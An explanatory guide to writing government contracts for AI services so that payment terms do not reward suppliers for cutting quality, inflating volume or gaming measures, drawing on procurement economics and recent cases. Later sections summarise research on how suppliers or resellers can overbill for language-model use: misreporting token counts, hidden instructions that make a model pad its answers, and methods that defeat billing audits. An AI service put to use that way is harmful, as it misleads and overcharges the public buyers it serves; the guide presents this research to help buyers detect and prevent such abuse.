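# Writing government contracts for AI services that avoid perverse incentives

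## Why contract terms change what an AI supplier does

In a government contract for AI services, a public body (the buyer) pays a company (the supplier) for software that answers questions, drafts documents, reviews claims or decides cases. The supplier may have built the underlying model or may resell another company's. The contract describes the service and sets out how the supplier earns money, such as by the user, by the case, by the month, or as a share of some saving. A contract term creates a perverse incentive when the supplier earns more by doing what the buyer or the public does not want. For example, a supplier paid for every benefit claim it closes earns more by closing a difficult claim quickly than by reviewing it twice.

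Economists developed most of the relevant theory by studying factory workers, teachers, prisons and road builders, well before governments started buying AI services. The theory applies to AI with few changes, but AI makes the problem worse in two ways. A buyer can rarely see how an AI system reached an answer, and the supplier can change the quality of every answer overnight by switching to a cheaper model or cutting the computing time for each case.

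### What governments buy, and how much

The simplest purchase is a user licence, which lets a member of staff use a chatbot or writing tool for a set period. More than 70 percent of staff at the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the federal government's human resources agency, use language models, and the agency offers its staff four AI tools (Jamison, 2026, *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*). Under the OneGov programme, the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, negotiates with a supplier once on behalf of all agencies.

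Agencies can also buy metered access to a model. Their own software sends text to the supplier's model, and the supplier bills by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. The agency has to build and run the rest of the system.

Governments also buy AI for official work on individual cases. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, describes software that the Department of Veterans Affairs acquired to analyse benefits claims, and face-matching software that the Department of Homeland Security licensed to help verify travellers' identity at airports. Errors in this software harm claimants and travellers, who have no part in the contracts.

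Finally, an integrator (usually a consultancy or an IT company) may adapt a model, often somebody else's, connect it to a department's records and run the result as a service. IBM's £13.5 million contract for generative AI projects at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions, which appears in *UK Public Sector AI Procurement Tracker* (Piggott, 2026), is broadly this kind of work. An integrator that pays a model developer for each use has a reason to keep that bill down.

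Most of the 44 contracts and agreements that GAO examined were for services rather than finished products. Officials in charge of some of the most sophisticated systems told GAO that the vendor's service affected performance more than the algorithms did. Agencies also received some AI they had not requested. For example, GSA bought software to track building maintenance, and the vendor added a chatbot that was not in GSA's requirements. Buying AI this way is quick, but it can leave the buyer with no contract terms covering the AI.

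Estimates of government spending on AI depend heavily on what counts as AI. In the UK, Piggott counted 2,224 public contracts worth £5.2 billion between January 2018 and 12 October 2026. Awards totalled £582 million in 2024, £1.18 billion in 2025, and between £1.5 billion and £1.6 billion in roughly the first ten months of 2026. These figures are the full values of contracts at signing, so they overstate what departments pay in any one year. The count relies on AI keywords in a contract's title or description, and nearly a fifth of the total value comes from one £1 billion supercomputer contract between the Met Office and Microsoft.

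In *Where does federal AI spending stand in 2026?* (2026), Denford, Dawson and Desouza found 1,743 new US federal contracts between September 2023 and March 2026 that mention AI in their descriptions. Agencies had committed $7.2 billion under these contracts and would pay $91.8 billion if they used them in full. The Defense Department accounted for 98.9 percent of that potential value. Deltek's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Spending Trends, FY 2022-2024* (2025) reported $5.6 billion of commitments over three fiscal years, with defence accounting for 72 percent. For January 2022 to September 2023, which falls within Deltek's period, Denford and colleagues had found only $675 million. The shorter span cannot explain a gap of that size, and most of it presumably comes from different definitions.

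AI remains a small part of public purchasing on either count. Federal agencies committed about $793 billion to contracts of every kind in fiscal 2025, according to GAO's *A Snapshot of Government-Wide Contracting for FY 2025* (2026). The $7.2 billion committed to AI over two and a half years is less than half a percent of spending at that rate. For anyone drafting terms now, it matters more that most of the $91.8 billion these contracts could carry has not yet been committed.

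### The supplier knows more than the buyer

A supplier may know that its claims-reviewing model often misreads handwritten medical notes, while the buyer has only seen a demonstration on typed ones.

Economists distinguish two problems that arise when a supplier knows more than the buyer. Adverse selection concerns facts the supplier knows before signing, such as the model's true error rate or running cost. Moral hazard concerns what the supplier does after signing that the buyer cannot observe, such as how many people check the system's output. *Economics of Procurement and Organizational Design* (Bouvard, Jullien and Martimort, 2025) organises its review of the theory around information and incentives. The two are linked because a buyer that could see everything could pay for the conduct it wanted.

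The American evidence suggests that the gap in knowledge is wide. Officials at all five agencies where GAO conducted interviews reported too little access to data scientists and software engineers, and difficulty understanding what AI costs. Staff on a Veterans Affairs project for automated decision support struggled to write the criteria for choosing a supplier because they lacked technical expertise. The Army rejected proposals to license targeting software for its XM-30 combat vehicle at around $300,000 per vehicle per year, which would have cost more than $500 million annually, not counting the vehicles themselves. GAO's sample was not representative, but it picked several of the agencies because their AI buying was relatively mature, so there is little reason to expect the rest of government to know more.

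### Paying for one task takes effort from another

If a supplier earns money for each claim it closes, its engineers will work on speed first and use whatever time is left to improve accuracy.

The standard account comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Earlier theory had treated incentive pay as a trade-off in which stronger rewards draw out more effort but make the worker's pay depend more on luck. Holmstrom and Milgrom added that most jobs have several parts, and that pay also affects how workers divide their attention among them. If output is easy to count but quality is not, a factory worker paid by the piece may produce more goods of worse quality. If the employer can police quality, the same worker may run the machines too hard. They also discuss a proposal to pay teachers by their pupils' test scores, which critics expected would lead teachers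 to neglect curiosity, creative thinking, and skill in writing and speaking.

If a worker cares only about the total attention a job takes, and not how it is divided among tasks, each extra hour goes to whichever task pays best. An employer who raises the reward for one task therefore draws attention away from the others, even though their rewards have not changed. Holmstrom and Milgrom derived from this that the best contract can be a flat wage that ignores measured performance, even when some of the work can be measured well. More generally, the harder one part of a job is to measure, the weaker the rewards should be for the parts that compete with it for attention. Holmstrom and Milgrom used this to explain why a magazine might pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a fixed salary.

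Unlike a single worker, a company can hire more people if the contract rewards both accuracy and speed. The result still holds for whatever the supplier has in short supply, which in AI services often means skilled engineers and computing capacity. The result also assumes that the supplier will do reasonable work without a bonus. Salaried employees usually do, but a company on a flat fee has less reason to if nobody checks its work, so a flat fee alone cannot be the general answer for government contracts. Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest restricting the competing activity instead of paying more for the neglected one. For example, a buyer that cannot measure the care taken over each case could forbid the supplier to close certain cases without human review.

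### No contract can specify everything

If a contract requires an answer within five seconds but does not specify the model, the supplier can switch to a cheaper, less reliable one and keep the savings.

*The Proper Scope of Government* (Hart, Shleifer and Vishny, 1997) models this situation and applies the model to private prisons. Contracts in the model are incomplete, because too many things can happen during a contract for anyone to list them all and agree in advance how to handle them. Whoever controls the facility decides what to do when the contract doesn't specify, and in a private prison that is the contractor. The contractor receives a fixed price and can put effort into cutting costs, improving quality, or both. Cutting costs usually lowers quality. The buyer may see all of this happening but could not prove it to a court, and none of it breaches the contract.

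Write *e* for the effort that goes into cutting costs, *s(e)* for the saving it produces and *d(e)* for the damage to quality. For the buyer and contractor taken together, cost-cutting should stop where one more pound of effort brings just one pound of saving after subtracting the damage:

s′(e) − d′(e) = 1

The contractor keeps the saving and bears none of the damage, and so carries on until

s′(e) = 1

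which it reaches only later, because each further saving is smaller than the last. Some invented figures show the size of the effect. Let the saving be 4√e and the damage be e, all in millions of pounds. The best level of effort is then 1: the supplier saves 4, quality falls by 1, the effort costs 1, and the two sides are 2 better off between them. The contractor prefers to spend 4. That saves 8, does damage of 4 and costs 4 in effort, so the joint gain is zero. The contractor's own profit has nevertheless gone up from 3 to 4. It has made one extra million by doing three extra millions' worth of damage.

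The same problem affects quality improvements, though less severely. A contractor with an idea for better quality earns nothing from it unless the government agrees to pay, and in Hart and colleagues' model the two split the gain equally. The contractor therefore invests too little in finding improvements. For example, an AI supplier that works out how to flag doubtful cases for human review faces this problem if its contract sets no price for flagging. Even so, a contractor has a stronger incentive than a public employee to find both improvements and savings. In the model, private provision costs less and quality may be higher or lower, so Hart and colleagues do not conclude that contracting out is always worse.

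How much of this applies to AI depends on two of their assumptions. The first is that the damage from an extra bit of cost-cutting never exceeds the saving, though they admit that it could, for instance if a prison stopped training its guards. The damage plausibly does exceed the saving in a system that decides benefit claims, since a wrongful refusal can cost a claimant months of income and save the supplier a few pence of computing. The second is that neither buyer nor contractor can switch to someone else once the work is under way. Competition during the contract would usually strengthen the case for a private supplier, which is one reason it matters so much whether a buyer can leave.

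Real AI contracts have gaps of this kind. The Federal Emergency Management Agency needed software to help communities write disaster plans and was short of time, so it ordered through an existing contract. Its officials told the Government Accountability Office that this limited the AI terms they could include, and that they could not require the vendor to do testing after the award. On Maven, a military image-analysis programme, officials found that without clear written requirements they could not hold vendors to their weekly deliverables.

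### The supplier's profit, term by term

A single expression holds most of what a contract writer needs from this theory:

profit = F + pV + bQ − C

F is a fixed fee, p the price per unit, V the volume of units the supplier bills, b the bonus for each point of measured quality Q, and C the cost of providing the service. A deduction for poor quality works like a bonus in reverse.

The fixed fee rewards winning the contract and keeping it. Once the contract is signed, the supplier receives the fee whether the work is good or bad. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's linear pay model, the fixed part of the pay does not affect the size of the joint gain, only how the two sides divide it. The volume term rewards billing more units, whether or not the buyer wants them, whenever another unit brings in more than it costs. The bonus rewards a higher score on whatever the buyer measures, and a supplier can raise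 the score by improving the service or by influencing the measurement. Every contract also has a cost term, even if nobody considered it when drafting, so a supplier with a fixed fee and no bonus still has one strong incentive, to spend less.

Contract terms also affect each other, so a bonus that looks generous by itself can be too small. In another invented example, a supplier reviews 100,000 claims a year for a fixed fee of £1 million plus £8 a claim, with a £200,000 bonus if its accuracy passes a set standard. Careful review, with a person checking the output, costs the supplier £6 a claim. Quick review costs £3 and misses the standard, so the supplier saves £300,000 a year and loses only the £200,000 bonus.

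| | Careful review | Quick review |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed fee | £1,000,000 | £1,000,000 |
| Price × volume | £800,000 | £800,000 |
| Quality bonus | £200,000 | £0 |
| Cost | −£600,000 | −£300,000 |
| Profit | £1,400,000 | £1,500,000 |

The supplier earns more by working quickly and giving up the bonus. To make careful work more profitable, the buyer must offer a bonus of more than £300,000, assuming perfect measurement. If the buyer's checks catch quick work only half the time, a supplier that cuts corners still has an even chance of collecting the bonus, so the bonus has to exceed £600,000. If the number of claims doubles, the saving from quick work also doubles, but a lump-sum bonus stays the same.

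The expression leaves out some motives. Suppliers want renewals and a good reputation with other departments, and their employees often care about doing the job well. These motives can keep quality up for years under a badly designed contract. They are weakest where nobody outside the company can see the quality, as is often the case when a government buys an AI system.

### Fixed prices and repaid costs

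The discussion so far has assumed that the supplier pays its own costs, but that depends on the type of contract. The Congressional Research Service's *Contract Types* explains the legal difference between the two basic forms of US federal contract. Under a fixed-price contract, a supplier whose costs exceed the price generally has to finish the work at a loss or default. Under a cost-reimbursement contract, the government repays the allowable costs of the specified work, up to an agreed total, and may add a fee.

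Repayment cancels C in the profit expression, so a supplier that gets its costs back plus a fixed fee earns only F. It gains nothing by economising or by switching to a cheaper model of lower quality. Holmstrom and Milgrom point to work by Jean-Jacques Laffont and Jean Tirole, who found that concerns about quality are one explanation for the use of cost-plus contracts in procurement. The fee has to stay fixed, because if it were a percentage of cost, every extra pound of spending would raise the supplier's profit. US law bars federal agencies from paying that way.

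Bajari and Tadelis (2001), in *Incentives versus Transaction Costs*, give a different reason to choose a fixed-price or a cost-plus contract. A full design costs the buyer money to write, but a less complete one will have to be changed more often later. A fixed price gives the supplier good reason to control costs, but each change must be negotiated with a supplier who is already in place and has little reason to offer a low price. A cost-plus contract, which repays the supplier's costs, weakens the incentive to control them but makes changes easy. Cost-plus contracts therefore suit complex projects, and fixed-price contracts suit simple ones.

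Changing a contract after signing can be expensive even when the work is easy to describe. In *Bidding for Incomplete Contracts*, Bajari, Houghton and Tadelis estimated that the costs of adapting highway paving work averaged about ten percent of the winning bid. Bidders included these expected costs in their prices. The distortions from bidders' private information and local market power were much smaller. Adaptation costs may well be a larger share of AI contracts, because AI systems are harder to specify than road surfaces and the technology changes faster, but this is an inference from highway contracts.

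On this reasoning, a standard licence should have a fixed price, but a custom system whose requirements are still unclear should not. US practice partly fits this pattern. The Department of Homeland Security paid a firm fixed price for its face-matching licence. Denford and colleagues found more AI contracts moving to firm fixed prices, which they read as a sign that both sides now understand the work. But contracts that settle the price order by order account for the largest share of potential value, and some cost-based contracts remain.

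Fixed-price and cost-reimbursement contracts both leave the supplier with perverse incentives. A fixed price gives the supplier a strong reason to cut any quality the contract doesn't specify, so the growing use of fixed prices helps only where the buyer can check what it receives. Under cost reimbursement, the buyer has to check spending instead of quality. This is difficult with AI because a supplier may run many customers' requests on the same computers and has some freedom in deciding how much of the bill to assign to each customer.

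### The rules in force

Four instruments shape these choices for American, British and European buyers in late 2026. None prescribes a payment formula, so whoever drafts the contract largely determines the incentives.

*Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), memorandum M-25-22 from the White House Office of Management and Budget, covers US federal agencies' purchases of AI systems and services. Issued on 3 April 2025, it replaced the Biden administration's M-24-18. It applies to contracts that follow from solicitations issued on or after 30 September 2025, and to older contracts that an agency extends after that date. It does not apply to the intelligence agencies, to AI in national security systems, or to common commercial products with some AI inside, such as a word processor. Because so much of the potential contract value is at the Defense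 Department, the exclusion for national security systems may mean that the memorandum does not cover a good deal of the money.

The memorandum is still in effect: GAO treated it as current in April 2026, and OECD's *OMB AI Acquisition Guidance (M-25-22)* (2026) listed it as active in July. Although it is called guidance, it binds executive branch agencies, as JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* explains. It binds suppliers only indirectly, through the terms that agencies put into contracts.

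GSA's clause 552.239-7001, by contrast, is itself a contract term, mainly about safeguarding government data, and it binds the supplier once it is in the contract. The first draft, GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), came out in March and covered AI capabilities in general. Industry objected strongly, and in June GSA published a second draft, described in Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), that dealt only with large language models. The final version took effect on 19 October 2026. It applies when the government buys a chatbot, an AI agent or another product in which a language model is a material feature, and government data goes into or comes out of the model. It does not apply if the contractor uses the model only in its own internal systems. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract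 Clause* (2026) reports that GSA had scheduled the clause to be added on 6 November to the Multiple Award Schedule, its large catalogue of pre-negotiated contracts.

GSA issued the clause as a class deviation, a departure from its own acquisition regulation that covers a whole category of contracts. The clause therefore applies as policy until GSA withdraws it or turns it into a regulation. *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026) reported that formal rulemaking with public comment would follow, but that GSA had given no dates. Contracting officers may also choose to add the clause to existing contracts.

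The UK's Procurement Act 2023, in force since 24 February 2025, governs how public bodies in England, Wales and Northern Ireland award and manage contracts above certain values. Suppliers can enforce it in court. Devolved Scottish authorities follow separate rules, and contracts that began under the earlier regulations generally stay under them. The Act covers AI purchases in the same way as purchases of other goods and services.

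The EU model contractual clauses for AI bind a buyer and a supplier only if they put them into a contract. A group of procurement specialists published the current version in March 2025 with support from the European Commission. It has a full set of clauses for systems that the EU's AI Act classes as high-risk and a lighter set for other systems. Public buyers attach the clauses as a schedule to an ordinary contract, which must still cover payment and liability because the clauses do not.

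## Choosing the unit of payment

In the expression profit = F + pV + bQ − C, the unit of payment is whatever V measures: users, tokens, cases, decisions or hours of labour. A contract can also leave V out and set a fixed fee. The choice matters because suppliers can usually influence how many units they bill, and some units are much easier to increase than others.

### The gain from one more unit

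A buyer can test any unit by working out what the supplier would gain from billing one more of it when nobody needs it:

gain = price − marginal cost − expected penalty

A supplier's gain from an extra unit is the payment for it minus the marginal cost and the expected penalty. Marginal cost is what the supplier spends to provide that unit, excluding anything it would have spent anyway, such as the cost of building the system. The expected penalty is the chance that the buyer discovers the unit was needless or wrong, multiplied by what the supplier then loses, including any payment it has to return. If the gain is large, the supplier has an incentive to do needless work, and if it is negative, the supplier does better by leaving work undone, including work the buyer wants.

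Suppose an AI system reviews 1,000,000 benefit claims a year at a marginal cost of $0.20 each. The buyer could pay $5 a case, $4.7 million plus $0.30 a case, or a flat $5 million. In a normal year, all three cost $5 million. Now suppose the supplier reviews 100,000 of the claims a second time for no good reason, and the buyer doesn't notice.

| Contract | Extra revenue | Extra cost | Supplier's gain |
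|---|---|---|---|
| $5 a case | $500,000 | $20,000 | $480,000 |
| $4.7 million plus $0.30 a case | $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 |
| $5 million fixed | $0 | $20,000 | −$20,000 |

A setting that sends too many doubtful claims back for another review looks like caution, but it has the same effect as a deliberate order to repeat 100,000 reviews.

The price also determines how good the buyer's checks have to be. If the buyer's only penalty is refusing to pay for the repeats it finds, it must find 96 of every 100 to make them unprofitable at $5 a case, but only one in three at $0.30. If it can find only one in ten, repeats stay profitable unless the supplier loses $48 for each one found at $5 a case, or $1 at $0.30.

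The mixed contract does well because its price per case is just above marginal cost. The supplier earns 10 cents on each genuine claim, so it has no reason to turn claims away when volumes rise. Under the flat fee, the supplier loses 20 cents on every claim, whether or not the claim is needed.

To set such a price, the buyer needs to know the supplier's marginal cost, which the supplier has an incentive to overstate. The cost also changes. If cheaper computing brings it down to 5 cents, the same 100,000 repeats earn the supplier $25,000. If the work turns out to need a better model at 40 cents, the supplier loses money on each claim and will try to avoid handling claims. A buyer can ask bidders to price the fixed and per-case parts separately and can reset the per-case price on agreed dates. The per-case price will never match the marginal cost exactly, but it only needs to be close.

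The test covers only the number of units and doesn't check how carefully the supplier handles each one. A supplier that cuts the cost of a review from 20 cents to 5 by using a weaker model keeps an extra $150,000 a year under all three contracts.

### Users, hours and cases

Under a per-user licence, the agency pays a fixed fee for each person, but the supplier's costs rise with use, so the supplier profits most from people who never log in. It gains by signing up as many staff as possible and by limiting the heaviest users, for example by capping their messages. If an agency buys a $20 monthly licence for every staff member and 70 percent of them use the tool, it pays about $29 a month per user. The Open Contracting Partnership's *Best practices in AI procurement*, a checklist for governments, advises buyers to budget for AI across the whole government rather than through a per-seat contract.

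Per-user licences make sense for a general writing or search tool whose users do similar amounts of work, provided the buyer can drop unused licences every few months. The bill is predictable once any promotional price ends, and the supplier cannot raise it by making answers longer. Licences make much less sense for software agents that work on their own, because one "user" may generate as much work as a whole office.

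Integrators often charge by the labour hour. If an hour costs the supplier $90 and it bills $150, every extra hour adds $60 to its margin. AI strengthens this old incentive to bill more hours. If a programmer uses a coding assistant to finish a ten-hour task in four hours, the supplier bills six fewer hours and loses $360 in margin. Hourly payment therefore gives the supplier a reason to avoid the savings that the government hopes to get from AI.

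Hourly payment can be the right choice for the first weeks of a project, when nobody knows how hard it will be to connect a model to an old records system. This follows from Bajari and Tadelis's argument that complex work suits contracts that are easy to change. US federal rules reserve labour-hour contracts for work whose extent or duration an agency cannot estimate with reasonable confidence, and they require a ceiling price. Once the first phase has shown how much work there is, the buyer can ask for a fixed price for the rest.

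Payment per case ties the bill to the work the public brings in. It also makes the supplier responsible for its own token costs, which it can control much better than the buyer can. The weak point is the definition of a case, because the supplier earns money from its own mistakes if a repeat review, a correction or a late document counts as a new case. It is safer to define a case as one application, including everything the supplier does on it for, say, twelve months. The 100,000 repeat reviews in the example would then earn the supplier nothing, even at $5 a case.

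Suppliers paid a single price per case also prefer easy cases. The buyer can address this by assigning cases in the order they arrive. It could instead pay more for difficult cases, but then the supplier gains by classifying cases as difficult. Payment per case therefore works best when cases cost about the same to handle and the supplier cannot influence how many there are.

### Decisions and traffic cameras

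Payment per decision works much like payment per case if the supplier receives the same amount whichever way it decides, with some extra pressure to close files quickly. If the contract pays only for one outcome, such as a refusal or a fraud alert, the supplier has a financial interest in finding against people.

American cities ran into this problem with red-light cameras. An extra ticket costs a camera company very little, so a fee of tens of dollars per ticket is nearly all profit. The company gains from tickets that a careful reviewer would throw out, and from putting cameras where many drivers miss the light by a fraction of a second, which may not be where the crashes happen. In San Diego, the contractor Lockheed Martin IMS received $70 for each paid ticket. In 2001 a state judge refused to admit the camera evidence in about 300 cases, partly because the fee gave the company a stake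 in the result.

Under section 21455.5 of California's Vehicle Code, a public agency may not pay a supplier of automated traffic enforcement equipment per citation or as a percentage of the revenue. The ban covers contracts signed, renewed or amended since the start of 2004. Banning only the fee per citation would have been easy to evade, since a share of the fines gives the company nearly the same incentive. Cities can instead pay a flat monthly fee per camera, so that the company earns nothing extra from one more ticket, although it may still suspect that a city will not renew cameras that bring in little money.

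The reasoning behind the statute also applies to AI systems that review claims, although the statute itself does not cover them. A fraud-detection system usually flags a claim when its score passes a threshold, so a supplier that earns $3 per flag could raise its income at almost no cost by lowering the threshold. Contingency fees, which pay a share of the money saved, create the same conflict with larger sums. If a buyer does pay per decision, it should pay the same for approvals and refusals, and take the money back when a decision proves wrong.

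### Fixed fees and the Deloitte refund

A fixed fee gives the supplier no units to inflate. The supplier then profits by spending less, as in Hart and colleagues' model, and the easiest savings are in work that the buyer is unlikely to check.

Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations gave Deloitte's Australian firm a contract originally worth about A$440,000. A letter in the department's *Documents released under FOI* shows that the contract concerned the Targeted Compliance Framework and included a statement of assurance as well as a report. The department published the report in July 2025. It cited academic papers that do not exist and included a fabricated quote, apparently produced by an AI tool, from a federal court judgment. Fortune (2025) reported that the department published a corrected version after Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney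 University, alerted the media. According to CFO Dive, Deloitte refunded just over A$97,000, or about 22 percent of the contract's original value.

Nobody has shown that the form of payment caused these errors, but the case fits the theory well. When a firm sells a report at a set price, an AI tool that drafts references saves hours of research, and skipping the check on those references saves more. The client receives a report of the same length either way. The expected penalty is also small. If the chance of discovery had been one in four, the expected loss from a refund of A$97,000 would have been about A$24,000, or 5.5 percent of the fee. Damage to the firm's reputation may well have hurt it more than the refund.

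The department, too, could easily have checked the references. A fixed fee is a good choice when the volume of work is steady and the buyer can, and does, inspect what it gets before making the last payment. For software, the Open Contracting Partnership similarly advises tying payments to tested functionality and to results once the system is in use. Inspection is harder when the supplier delivers a million answers a year instead of one report. The buyer then has to keep checking random samples, because the supplier can change the model at any time.

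### What a token bill contains

Charging for access to a model by the token has a sound basis, because the computing cost of an answer rises roughly in line with its length. The price per token can therefore stay closer to marginal cost than the price of a licence or a case. A typical charge for one request is:

charge = (input − cached input) × input price + cached input × cached price + output × output price

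Input is the text the buyer sends. Cached input is text the supplier has already processed for an earlier request and can reuse at a lower price. Output is what the model writes, and it usually costs the most.

Output also includes text that the buyer may never see. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers. Most large suppliers hide this reasoning or show only a summary, partly so that competitors cannot train their own models on it, but they still charge for it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) cites OpenAI's and Google's documentation of these charges. In *The Reasoning Tax* (2026), which breaks down the cost of running models on standard tests, reasoning tokens account for a median of 94.7 percent of the cost of runs that use reasoning. When OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered graduate-level science questions,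 reasoning made up 76.7 percent of the cost at the "high" effort setting and 85.5 percent at the next setting up. Higher effort generally brought only small gains in accuracy.

A lower price per token often does not mean a lower bill. *The Price Reversal Phenomenon* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine kinds of task. In 21.8 percent of the pairwise comparisons, the model with the lower listed price cost more to use, in the worst case 28 times as much. In a later version of the study, the share was about one in three. Tokens are also not a standard measure of text. In the tests reported in *Switchcraft* (2026), which describes a system for choosing between models, one model's tokenizer (the software that divides text into tokens) produced about twice as many input tokens as the others.

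Settings also affect cost. *The Price of Thinking* (Moon, 2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 competition mathematics problems, running each five times with reasoning effort set to "high" and five times with the setting left blank. According to the documentation, a blank setting also means high effort. Yet calls cost an average of 8.0 cents with the explicit setting and 7.0 cents without it, a difference of about 15 percent. Accuracy was 92.7 percent with the explicit setting and 91.3 percent without it, a difference that could easily be chance. Costs also varied widely between calls. With the explicit setting, the median call cost about 4 cents and the most expensive cost 59 cents, so a department that budgets from a few sample questions could badly misjudge its costs.

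Buyers should compare bids on the cost per correctly finished case, not the price per token. To measure this cost, they should run a few hundred of the department's own cases through each system, with the settings the supplier will use in service.

### Counts the buyer cannot verify

The supplier counts the tokens, and the same text can be split into tokens in several ways, each with a different count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that answers "Damascus" in two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The supplier could report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge double. The customer would see the same word and could not prove the overcharge.

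Contracts could require suppliers to disclose how likely the model was to produce each token, since an unnatural division of the text into tokens would look suspicious. Artola Velasco and colleagues proved that finding the longest division that still looks plausible is NP-hard, which means that no efficient method is known and probably none exists. But a dishonest supplier can overcharge without finding the longest one. The researchers wrote a simple program that splits some tokens and reports the result only if it passes the plausibility check, and tested it on answers to 600 real user prompts. For one small Llama model, it raised the bill by up to 11.2 percent when the model had a wide choice of words, and by 0.28 percent when the choice was narrower. The extra revenue exceeded the cost of running the program.

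Competition on price can make over-reporting of tokens worse. A supplier that charges 20 percent less per token than a rival but reports 25 percent too many tokens earns the same per answer, and it wins the customers who compare listed prices. A public tender that awards the contract to the lowest price per token encourages suppliers to do this.

Artola Velasco and colleagues propose charging by the character. The argument is short. To remove any gain from misreporting, two ways of dividing the same text must cost the same. Any token can be divided into its single characters, so its price must equal the sum of the prices of those characters. If every character has the same price, the only formula left is:

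charge = number of characters × price per character

A supplier that switches from charging per token to charging per character can keep its average margin by multiplying its old token price by the average number of tokens per character. At $10 per million tokens and one token for every four characters, the new price is $2.50 per million characters. A buyer can check the character count with any word processor, but only for text it can see, and most of what it pays for is hidden reasoning.

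Researchers have tried to audit the hidden reasoning without revealing it. In *CoIn*, by Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), the supplier turns its reasoning into numerical fingerprints and locks them into a record it cannot later alter. An outside auditor then picks samples, confirms that they belong to the record, and tests whether they are relevant to the answer. In their experiments, the method caught up to 94.7 percent of inflated bills, but only 40.1 percent when the supplier had forged a tenth of the tokens. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026) defeated this and two other audits in *Token Inflation*. They argue that no audit based on the supplier's own evidence can guarantee the token count without metering in secure hardware, cryptographic proof or a third party that runs the work again.

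This research shows that suppliers could misreport token counts, but not that the major developers do. The possibility alone matters to a contract writer because, if the buyer cannot check the count, the expected penalty for misreporting in the marginal-gain test is close to zero.

### Honest counts of needless text

A supplier can also raise the bill without miscounting, by having the model produce more text. In *The More It Says, the More You Pay*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested five ways of doing this on four openly available models. The simplest is a hidden instruction that tells the model to explain itself more fully. Each method made answers more than ten times as long on average, while accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. Charging by the character would not prevent this, because the longer answers do contain more characters.

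Chen and colleagues also devised a test that a customer can run from outside the service. It sends each question twice, the second time with an added request that lengthens the answer. The second answer is normally much longer, but the difference is small if the service already pads its answers, because there is little room to add more. With 20 questions, the test performed well on the four models and wrongly flagged an honest service less than 2 percent of the time on average. It also flagged seven of 15 live services that offer access to OpenAI's GPT models. A flag does not prove dishonesty, because the researchers could not see how the services worked and an undisclosed instruction may be meant to improve the answers. But a department could run the same 40 requests before signing and a few times a year afterwards for very little money.

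Services that use AI agents can inflate the bill with extra requests as well as extra words. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) uses the term "call inflation" for the extra requests. An agent that checks its work three times may be careful or wasteful, and the bill looks the same either way. A limit on tokens per case limits the extra charges, but it can also cut short the work on a difficult case.

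### Integrators and percentage mark-ups

Many departments will buy tokens through an integrator or reseller. In *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026) sent the same set of questions through ten commercial resellers and compared the charges with the resellers' published prices. For OpenAI's GPT-4o model, eight billed correctly, and the other two overcharged by 7.6 percent and 62.8 percent. One of the eight that billed correctly still charged about 4.5 times as much as OpenAI for a similar amount of text. Seven of the ten recorded no cached input, while OpenAI billed almost half of the input at its lower cached price. Lin and colleagues also found signs that some resellers had substituted another model for the one requested, a problem to address through the buyer's audit rights.

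A reseller can also bill one genuine request twice and leave another out, so that every receipt looks valid and the total adds up. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) presents a system to prevent this. The reseller and the developer both sign a record of each request that passes between them, and an auditor matches those records one for one with the items on the bill. Signing added 54 to 66 milliseconds to each request, which a department reviewing claims would not notice. The method depends on signed records reaching the auditor, so it offers less protection if the two companies collude.

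The integrator's fee often matters more than billing errors. Suppose the integrator passes on the developer's charges and adds 15 percent. It earns $150,000 on a token bill of $1 million, and $300,000 if it designs the system so badly that the bill doubles. Choosing a concise model, reusing cached text or stopping needless checks would reduce its fee.

The US bans cost-plus-a-percentage-of-cost contracts because they reward contractors for raising costs. American courts and the federal audit office look for four features: the percentage is set in advance, it applies to actual costs, the total payment is uncertain when the parties sign, and that total rises as the costs rise. An integrator's 15 percent mark-up on whatever the AI developer charges appears to have all four. A fixed price per token that includes the integrator's margin probably falls outside the ban, because the buyer pays a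 known rate rather than a share of actual costs, but it still rewards the integrator for every extra token. A contract writer should avoid both, whether or not the ban applies.

Two other arrangements are better. The integrator can pass on the developer's invoices at cost and earn a fixed fee for its own work, so it gains nothing from waste but has little reason to save. Or it can charge per case and pay for the tokens itself, so that every wasted token reduces its profit. The second suits finished services such as claims review, although the integrator may then cut back on reasoning that difficult cases need. Paying for tokens directly suits an agency that runs its own software, can measure the cost of each finished case, and has not promised a minimum spend. Either way, the buyer needs to know who earns what. Under Vought's memorandum, agencies may favour bidders that disclose which integrators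 and other subcontractors they use, how they chose them, and how their involvement affects the price.

### Signs of abuse in the data

When a supplier exploits a unit of payment, the buyer's records show a pattern specific to that unit. None of the patterns below proves abuse, and each has at least one innocent explanation that the buyer should rule out first.

| Unit of payment | Pattern to look for | Possible innocent explanation |
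|---|---|---|
| User | Many licences go unused for a month or more | Staff are still waiting for training |
| Token | Tokens per finished case rise but accuracy does not | Applicants are sending longer documents |
| Case | Cases grow faster than the number of applicants | A change in the law requires reassessments |
| Decision | The outcome that pays becomes more common, and more appeals succeed | A new kind of fraud has appeared |
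| Labour hour | Hours per task stay the same after the supplier adopts AI tools | Only the harder tasks are left |
| Fixed fee | Computing time per case falls and errors on a fixed set of test cases rise | The test cases no longer reflect current rules |

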